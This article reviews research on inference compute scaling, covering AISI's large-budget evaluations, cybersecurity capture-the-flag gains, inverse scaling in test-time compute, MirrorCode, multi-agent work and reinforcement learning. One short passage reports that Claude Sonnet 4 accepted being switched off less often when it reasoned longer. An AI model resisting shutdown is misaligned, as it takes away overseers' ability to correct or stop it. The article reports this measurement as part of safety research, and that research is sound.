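Researchers call this measure pass@k. It overstates what a user gets whenever nobody can tell which attempt is right. Someone who picks one of the ten answers at random will still be right only 10% of the time. Taking a vote among the answers helps if the right one is the most common. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, a vote among enough attempts will almost always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, adding attempts makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

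The formula is also misleading when $p$ is an average over many tasks. If a model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average is 10%, and it still solves only 10% of the tasks when given ten attempts at each.

Agents use inference compute on long runs with tools, which sometimes last for hours. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness may replace the early part of a long run with a summary, which is called compaction. A developer can also run many agents at the same time, either on separate parts of a problem or on alternative approaches to it.

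### What happens beyond the usual budget

Benchmarks normally stop a model after a set number of tokens, steps or minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) tested what models can do beyond those limits. The study comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

The main experiment used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, which came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model had ten runs at every task on five benchmarks. In five of the runs, the harness told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. In the other five, the harness confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model could then submit up to 999 times, but the run stopped early if another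 model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The token budget covered everything the model read and wrote.

The benchmarks were FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam or HLE (specialist questions from many disciplines), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) and the hard part of HealthBench (medical conversations, graded against doctors' criteria). The table shows the average gain from raising the typical budget to the study's limit. The last column divides that gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

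| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

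The FrontierMath figure is unreliable. It comes from only twelve problems, each worth more than 8 points, so the average gain is about one and a half more problems solved. Newer models may also have seen some of these public problems in training.

Scores on TerminalBench rose about as little as on SWE-Bench Pro, but the study raised its token budget by only 37%, from a typical limit of 7.3 million. Per tenfold increase in budget, its gain is close to FrontierMath's. That rate is rough because it comes from such a small increase, but all six models were still improving noticeably when they reached the limit. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold, yet its scores barely rose because every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The typical budgets are also approximate, since some benchmarks limit minutes or steps, which the researchers converted into tokens.

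McFadyen and colleagues also used earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models. Ten models attempted 71 "capture-the-flag" exercises with up to 50 million tokens each. In these exercises, an agent must find a hidden string by exploiting weaknesses in a computer system. All ten models were still improving at the limit. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at the limit, the oldest had stalled early, and the newest, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the attack.

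AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that scores on cybersecurity tasks rise log-linearly with the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That would be a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would then take another 50 million tokens, for a total of 100 million.

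*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, plots scores on several benchmarks against tokens used and concludes that performance reaches a plateau. Shrinking gains per extra token don't establish a plateau, since scores on a log-linear curve keep rising even as those gains shrink. MIRI's trend line also joins the averages of the ten best-scoring models at each level of token use, so it partly reflects differences between models. In AISI's data, plateaus are common on some benchmarks and absent on others over the range tested.

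### The effect of knowing which answers are right

Part of the measured gain comes from feedback on whether each submission was correct. On HLE, going past the typical budget added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The gain from a model's first submission to its eventual success was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, 16.0 points against 12.7, and on the other three benchmarks feedback had no statistically clear effect on eventual success.

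If a model is told whether its answer is correct, it can keep working on a wrong answer and stop before it spoils a right one. In ordinary use it usually doesn't get this feedback, because someone who needs to ask an HLE question can't tell the model whether its answer is correct. Programming and formal mathematics are exceptions, because developers can often run tests and software can check proofs.

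Even the results without feedback are somewhat generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any submission was correct. A model that replaced a correct answer with a wrong one still got full credit. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. SWE-Bench Pro scores did not fall, because models that found a working solution kept it. In a small pilot, having another model choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

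The researchers also compared one long run with ten separate runs, each a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any of them found the answer.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs, any correct | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
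| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

On HealthBench, "correct" here means scoring above the median. Ten runs help most on the medical advice and specialist question benchmarks, where a user would also have the most trouble picking out the good answer. On the other three benchmarks, ten runs do better only when each has somewhere between half a million and 3 million tokens, and even then the gain is small.

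HLE also shows that the formula can be badly wrong when $p$ is an average. If every question had a 41.7% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would solve more than 99% of them. They actually solved 60.6%. The shorter runs explain some of the shortfall, but most of it is probably because models nearly always solve some questions and almost never solve others.

### Why AISI's July figures are larger

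AISI's July research summary, *More compute, more capability*, reports much larger gains. In AISI's tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22% on mathematics and academic tasks, though the budget for HLE stopped at 5 million.

For the software benchmarks, the starting point explains most of the difference. The June comparison began at 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, after models had made most of their gains. The July comparison began at 1 million tokens, so it included much more of those gains.

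The most likely explanation for the 22% is that the July figures are relative increases, while the June figures are percentage points. Starting from fewer tokens can't explain it, because the June comparison also began at 1 million tokens on FrontierMath, and began far lower on HLE, at 64,000. FrontierMath's average score rose by 11.7 points, from about 51% to about 62.5%, which is a relative increase of about 23%. If the July figures are relative, the two publications are compatible, and the gains are real but smaller than "25%" suggests.

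### Newer models make better use of large budgets

The older models in the June study tended to level off sooner. On FrontierMath, for example, Opus 4 and GPT-5 stopped improving earlier than their successors, which mostly kept gaining as the budget grew. To find out what had changed, McFadyen and colleagues compared the generations task by task on the five main benchmarks and the capture-the-flag exercises, and separated three kinds of improvement.

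Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. It rose with each generation on all six benchmarks, and on four of them the gains were larger on harder tasks. Reliability, which is how often a model succeeds on the tasks within its reach, rose on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency is the number of tokens a model writes to solve a task within its reach. Newer models used fewer tokens on four benchmarks but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath or HLE.

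This comparison could be unfair to newer models, because the harder tasks they newly solve may need more tokens. The researchers repeated it using only tasks that every model could solve, and the overall pattern remained. Most of the progress between generations came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less came from using fewer tokens. Although newer models did better on average, AISI found in the July summary that they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

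Newer models also gained less from being restarted. On all five main benchmarks, the advantage of ten short runs over one long run shrank as models improved. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long run than with ten short ones, even though the short runs gave them ten chances at the right answer. Newer models can more often notice a mistake and recover from it, whereas an older model may need a fresh start.

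### How a larger budget lengthens the time horizon

Budgets also affect time horizons. On its capture-the-flag exercises, AISI estimated each model's horizon at an 80% success rate. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened this horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If the horizon $H$ grows as a power of the budget $B$, the exponent is

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln(14/2)}{\ln(50/2.5)} = \frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20} \approx 0.65$$

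Doubling the tokens would then make the horizon about 1.6 times longer, and doubling the horizon would take about 2.9 times the tokens. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours over the same token range, which gives an exponent of 0.60. Each estimate uses only two rounded points, which are too few to show whether the exponent stays constant between or beyond them.

Under this power law, returns diminish far more gently than the log-linear scores suggest. Each doubling of the compute budget adds a fixed number of points to the score, but it multiplies the length of task a model can manage. Both patterns can fit the same runs because the tasks in a benchmark usually range from minutes to many hours, and each multiplication of the manageable length brings another batch of them within reach.

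AISI also compared 78 of its own tasks with 211 software tasks from METR. The fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take, though individual tasks varied widely around this trend. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A budget 20 times larger lengthened the horizon sevenfold, less than the 20-fold increase expected if tokens were the only obstacle and the number needed were strictly proportional to human time. The difference may arise because long tasks offer more opportunities for a mistake that no budget can repair.

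The token budget also changes how fast progress appears. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI estimated that horizons on these exercises had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Among models released over the most recent year, the trend was about 60% steeper when measured with 50 million tokens.

AI can use more tokens without becoming more expensive relative to people. *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separates two causes of rising inference costs: models take on tasks that would cost more for a human to do, and they cost more relative to a human doing the same task. AISI's example shows both. The token budget rose 20-fold and the tasks that models could manage became seven times longer, so the budget per hour of human work rose nearly threefold, from 1.25 million to about 3.6 million tokens.

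### When longer working lowers the score

Reasoning for longer can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models on tasks designed to show this effect. On some tasks, they asked for longer or shorter reasoning and compared the results. They also collected five answers to each question without specifying a length, and compared the answer with the shortest reasoning to the one with the longest.

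In one task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has. The answer was always two, but irrelevant statistics or computer code surrounded the question. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning. When it was told to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with statistics and about 80% with code. When DeepSeek R1 was given no set length, its accuracy with five distractions fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, and with code it improved when the model was told to reason more.

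In their written working, models often raised the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant material and tried to use all of it. They also treated easy questions as famous hard ones. One question mentioned a room where two people probably share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models began calculating probabilities as if they had been asked about the birthday paradox. Adding distractions to such questions sometimes raised accuracy, because it made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

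A more realistic task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it several examples of students and their grades largely corrected this.

The evidence of harm is weaker for logic puzzles. All three models that Gema and colleagues examined in detail did worse in their longest answers, but those answers may have been long because the model had already made a mistake and was working to correct it. When the researchers set the length themselves, the results were mixed. They found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, so longer reasoning doesn't lower scores on every kind of task. The harm appeared mostly where a short answer was already right and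 further reasoning gave the model more chances to replace it with a wrong one.

Longer reasoning can change a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. In a test of whether models would accept being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 60% of its answers, but in only 47% with longer reasoning. For o3, the figure rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety tests showed little consistent effect.

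### Runs of a billion tokens

No model could finish the tasks at the other extreme in a few thousand tokens. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, built with METR, in which an agent must recreate an entire program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and test its own version any number of times. The copy passes only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test. About a third of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it can't pass by storing the expected outputs.

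The original study allowed up to 1 billion tokens per attempt for most of the 25 programs, and more for the largest. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI and METR think the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so they count as failures under the strict rules. Another run continued for 19 days without human help.

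Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode in early July 2026 with 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The benchmark's developers estimated that leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported. The difference reflects better models rather than larger budgets. MirrorCode does show that models can make good use of a very large budget, whereas most coding benchmarks stop them after they spend $1 to $10. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that every model still failed the most complex programs, despite budgets far above the usual ones. The public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt and includes only the medium and large programs, and Epoch AI warns that its scores are not comparable with those in the original paper.

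Contamination is a concern because the programs are open-source and models have probably seen their code in pretraining. But models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had apparently memorised. Memorisation may have helped, but it therefore can't explain the results on its own.

MirrorCode is unusually well suited to long runs because the agent can use the original program to find out exactly what its copy should do in almost any situation, and can use the visible tests to find its mistakes. Another Epoch AI benchmark, EBR-bench, has models play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes. As of July, Epoch AI had found little evidence that they did, and extra attempts help much less when a model doesn't learn from earlier ones.

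### Do many agents help?

A group of agents can divide a long task that a single agent would have to work through one step at a time. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that more agents get through a large number of problems faster, but doubts that they let AI solve much harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether. He argues that forecasts of runaway AI progress assume far better returns from parallel work than anyone has measured.

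Part of his case follows from arithmetic. If a share $s$ of a job has to happen in sequence and $n$ agents divide the rest perfectly, they finish it faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s+(1-s)/n}$$

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, ten agents are 5.3 times faster than one, a hundred are 9.2 times faster, and ten thousand are just under ten times faster. This standard calculation from computer engineering ignores the time agents spend coordinating and passing on each other's mistakes, so the actual speedup is smaller.

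The kind of task also matters. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* compares single agents with several ways of organising a team. On financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions at once, a team with a central coordinator did 80.9% better than a single agent. On a task whose steps depended on each other, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks.

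Some gains credited to teamwork among agents may come from using more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) attributes many of them to this and notes that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool used 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same total budget, as AISI did when it split one long run into ten.

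The best evidence against Naam comes from mathematics. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as open for roughly 90 years. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. Naam's distinction between solving problems faster and solving harder ones matters much less for problems of that size, because nobody would wait a century for the answer.

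Many attempts are most valuable when the results can be checked, which is also true of formal mathematics. OpenAI published the proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, so agents don't have to guess which of their ideas worked. If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. Without a way to check the attempts, the agents couldn't tell which one had succeeded.

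The proof still doesn't measure the return to adding agents. OpenAI used a new internal model as well as a large group of agents, and without runs using 100 or 1,000 agents, nobody can say how much the last 9,000 contributed. Naam's curves have the opposite weakness, since he extrapolates from small groups of agents to a billion. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, found it persuasive but wondered how much it mattered while the underlying models were improving steadily. Returns to parallel work may also change. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats the ability to use a lot of research effort at once as a technology that can hold progress back but can also improve.

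## Do reasoning models gain from better training or from longer answers?

A reasoning model may outscore its predecessor because training has taught it to get more from each token, or because it can make good use of many more tokens. A developer pays for training only once but for longer answers at every use. Ord estimates that RL added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, and that their best scores took about 30 times as many tokens per answer. Leading developers were already spending more on running their models than on training them, so a 30-fold increase in running costs mattered far more than a 1% increase in training costs.

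### Comparing answers of equal length

Ord tried to separate the two effects in an October 2025 essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. The method requires scores for a reasoning model and for its base model, which is the model before RL. Companies seldom identify the base model, so Ord assumed that Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, started from the version of Sonnet 3.5 released in October 2024.

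He plotted Sonnet 3.7's scores at several answer lengths against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and they fell close to a straight line. Then he added the base model's score at its much shorter answer length. The vertical gap between that point and the line is the gain from training, because it is measured at the same number of tokens for both models. The rest of the improvement, up the line to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes from longer answers.

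| Benchmark | Content | Gain from training | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | Hard competition problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Practice papers for a US mathematics contest | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers used about 30 times the base model's tokens on MATH and more than ten times on GPQA Diamond.

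If Sonnet 3.7 started from a better model than Sonnet 3.5, part of the gain at equal length came from that starting model, and RL contributed even less. The straight line is also a simplification. Ord thinks an S-curve would suit the mock AIME better, but with every S-curve he fitted, the gain from training was still much smaller than the gain from longer answers. A greater weakness is that the estimate comes from only one pair of models.

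Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Anson Ho and Arden Berg (August 2025), had found a more even split using the same data. Ho and Berg expressed each gain as the increase in pretraining compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Moving from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7 with "extended thinking" was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase. Training and extended thinking contributed about equally, which would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

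Most of the disagreement between Ho and Berg and Ord comes from how they count some of the tokens. Even with extended thinking switched off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.5. Ho and Berg attribute the benefit of those extra tokens to training, while Ord attributes it to length. On MATH, Ord's line rises about 19 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, so doubling or tripling the tokens adds 6 to 9 points. Counting those points as a gain from training would raise training's share of the 34-point gain from 18% to between 34% and 44%.

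Neither method shows what would have happened without RL. As Ord points out, Sonnet 3.7 benefited from long answers because RL had taught it to use them. Suppose the base model would have stopped improving at its usual answer length. If Ord had given it 30 times the tokens before adding the training, the tokens would have added nothing and the training all 34 points. His order makes sense for working out costs, because someone has to pay for the extra tokens at every use, but it doesn't show that an untrained model could have had 82% of the gain just by writing more.

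### How much more RL compute buys

Ord then looked at what developers gain by scaling up RL itself. His main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The chart plots o1's score on AIME, the real version of the mathematics contest, against RL compute in one half and inference compute in the other, both on logarithmic scales. Increasing inference compute by a factor of about 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

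The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line. If a tenfold increase in inference adds twice as many points as a tenfold increase in RL, then matching the gain from $k$ times the inference takes $k^2$ times the RL. Three times the inference adds about as many points as ten times the RL, and 100 times the inference adds as many as 10,000 times the RL. The 10,000 is very sensitive to the slopes, because their ratio is the exponent. With the rounded scores above, the ratio is 60/33, or about 1.8, and the 10,000 falls to about 4,300.

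A chart from the launch of o3 gives some support to the estimate. Across four tenfold increases in RL compute, the score on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord also compared o3 with o1. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match it, as the rule predicts. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which fits the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the models may have differed in other ways, but if they did, RL may have contributed even less than Ord's rule implies.

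Scaling up RL was cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. Raising its cost from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining increases the total training bill by only about 9%. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL spending multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart in xAI's launch video suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap gains from scaling RL were nearly over. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI also expected RL growth to slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year once RL took up most of the training budget.

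Jean-Stanislas Denain replied to Ord in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Denain agrees that RL helps largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, and that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference compute, adding more of that compute is often more efficient than adding RL. But Denain considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the o1 chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axes, and slopes on such charts often depend on details that outsiders don't know. Denain adds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, so the burden of long answers may not last.

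The missing numbers don't prevent a comparison of slopes, which requires only relative figures. Ord's paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* includes another copy of the chart with relative compute marked on both axes, which confirms the factor of 100. A more serious objection is that better methods can change the slope. Denain points out that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small share of the cost, and that methods have probably improved a good deal since. By Ord's arithmetic, an RL method with twice the slope would need only 100 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference compute.

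Denain's example of a better method comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) comparing RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning mathematics. For each method, they fitted the share of held-out problems solved, $R$, as a function of RL compute, $C$:

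$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that yields half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Their recipe, ScaleRL, had the highest ceiling of those they compared, at 61%. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Denain reads their chart as showing that ScaleRL has more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL method. That comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3 did.

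These curves also level off. If $B$ is 2, about its value for ScaleRL in one comparison, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes nine times the compute, and little gain remains after that. OpenAI's scores kept rising over a much wider range of compute, possibly because a company can add harder problems and start from a better base model, whereas Khatri and colleagues kept the model and training problems fixed. When Khatri and colleagues used a larger model, it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

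Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens in training instead of 14,000, although this slowed progress at first. Some of the gain from more RL compute therefore comes from the model's ability to use longer answers, which cost more to generate.

A short training run may not reveal that gains will level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted a log-linear curve and an S-curve to two RL runs, then continued training to nearly twice the compute. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable on the early data. With further training, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Forecasts were much less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

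By late 2026 there was some evidence that progress had not required enormous RL runs. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, relays Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including RL, though a commenter noted that the largest may have used more. Ord had estimated that 2025's models used about $10^{25}$ FLOP in pretraining and thought their RL used not much less. A limit of $10^{26}$ FLOP leaves no room for another 10,000-fold increase in RL, so better methods, data and base models, or longer answers, must account for much of the improvement since then.

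### Does RL add new abilities?

Reinforcement learning might give a model new abilities, or it might make the model more reliable at things it could already sometimes do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If the base model solves a problem in at least one of 256 attempts, it could already reach the solution before reinforcement learning.

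RL can raise the score on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems a model can ever solve. On a two-problem test, for example, a base model might solve the first problem 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. If RL raises the first figure to 60% and lowers the second to zero, the average score on one attempt rises from 5.5% to 30%. But if a problem counts as solved when any of 256 attempts succeeds, the base model would average 96% and the RL-trained model, which never solves the second problem, would average 50%.

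Yue and colleagues found that RL-trained models beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. The researchers also read answers to check that the base models weren't just guessing. Among the hardest school mathematics problems that each model solved, the base model had given valid reasoning at least once for 24 out of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 out of 25.

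Later experiments on similar problems mostly agree. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. It solved 23.5% on the first of those attempts, so the problems were not far beyond its ability before RL.

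The reversal does not always occur. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved. The training raised the model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. The same training reduced the range of problems the model could solve on AIME 2024.

Cheng and colleagues explain both results as changes in how often the model uses each strategy it already has. RL can make a rare strategy common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts, or make another so rare that it disappears. Neither change requires a new strategy. They did find that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time,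 so this is weak evidence that RL created new strategies.

Some studies report that RL does extend what a model can do, but they allow too few attempts to settle the matter. In *KARL* (2026), an RL-trained agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised success within 32 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at 256 attempts, but its method includes guidance from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can add abilities.

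On long tasks, reliability is harder to distinguish from new ability. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied agents that act, see the result and act again. Unlike the models in Yue's tests, their RL-trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew. Yet the trained agents didn't generally make better individual decisions. In the same situation, the trained agent chose the better next action only 46.8% of the time on a programming benchmark and 42.8% on FrozenLake, a grid game.

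The RL-trained agents were much better at recovering from mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action, the trained agent made the better next choice about two-thirds of the time on both tasks. It then finished the programming tasks 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model. Recovery takes extra turns, so RL's advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when the researchers limited the number of turns. In a comparison like Ord's, made at the shorter length, most of such a gain would be counted as an effect of length, even though training had made it possible.

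The base model was also fairly likely to take each action the trained agent took, but it was unlikely to complete a whole run successfully. On a 20-step task, a model that gets each step right half the time would finish about once in a million attempts, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 12% of the time. RL would not have taught the second model any step that the first couldn't take, but in practice only the second can do the task.

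### Improving beyond the effort seen in training

If RL teaches a model to use long answers, the longest answers in training might limit how long it can usefully work. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that have such a limit from models that don't. Suppose a developer capped a model's output at 100,000 tokens per task during RL. A model with the limit would stop improving at about 100,000 tokens in later use, while a model without it would keep improving at a million or more. Tillman calls this continued improvement "compute extrapolation".

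To keep a single very long training task from distorting the comparison, Tillman sets the threshold $N$ so that 99% of training compute went to tasks using no more than $N$ each. Beyond this threshold, a model's score with compute $C$ can be written as

$$f(N) + p\,[f(C)-f(N)]$$

where $f$ is the curve fitted below $N$, continued to the right. If $p$ is 1, the model improves as quickly as before, and if $p$ is 0, it has stopped improving. For example, if a model gains 20 points per tenfold increase up to 100,000 tokens and $p$ is then 0.5, going from 100,000 to a million tokens adds 10 points. Tillman also defines a ceiling, the multiple of $N$ at which improvement ends. A ceiling of 20 would mean that this model stops improving at 2 million tokens.

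Tillman puts o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the first group and thinks developers began to master the second kind of scaling only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders have to infer which kind a model reflects, because they seldom know how much compute it used per task in training. AISI found that older models levelled off sooner, while newer ones often kept improving. This fits Tillman's account, but it would also fit if developers had simply trained the newer models on longer tasks. A note by METR (2026) suggests that new models tend to make the most difference when spending is high, reaching scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Either explanation could account for this too.

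The longest runs are harder to explain by training on longer attempts. In MirrorCode, one agent worked for 19 days. If RL had to wait for attempts of that length to finish before each update, a developer could update the model only about 19 times in a year. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations took about 880,000 agent-hours, and projects of that size are unlikely to have taken up even 1% of the system's training compute. In both cases, performance probably kept improving well beyond the amount of effort seen in training, but neither case shows how much less each extra token contributed.

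Tillman expects extra tokens to raise performance furthest in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check its progress. Developers there could train models on fairly short tasks and still see gains on much longer ones, with users paying for the extra tokens. Where progress is harder to judge, even a very large token budget may add little until models learn to detect small improvements in their own work.

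## What does MMLU measure, and why did its scores stop rising?

Much of the evidence about longer answers and RL comes from mathematics and programming, while MMLU covers far more subjects. It was the standard test for comparing models for several years, and people often cite its flat recent scores as a sign that progress has slowed.

### How the test works

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU to measure what models had learned in pretraining. The best models had matched people within about a year on two earlier tests, a set of language tasks called GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice papers for medical licensing exams. The questions cover 57 subjects, ranging from elementary to professional level, with at least 100 test questions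 in each.

Every question has four options, so guessing yields 25%. One high-school mathematics question is how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, because both ends count. Other questions take years of study, such as one about which damaged blood vessel would explain a patient's low calcium after thyroid surgery.

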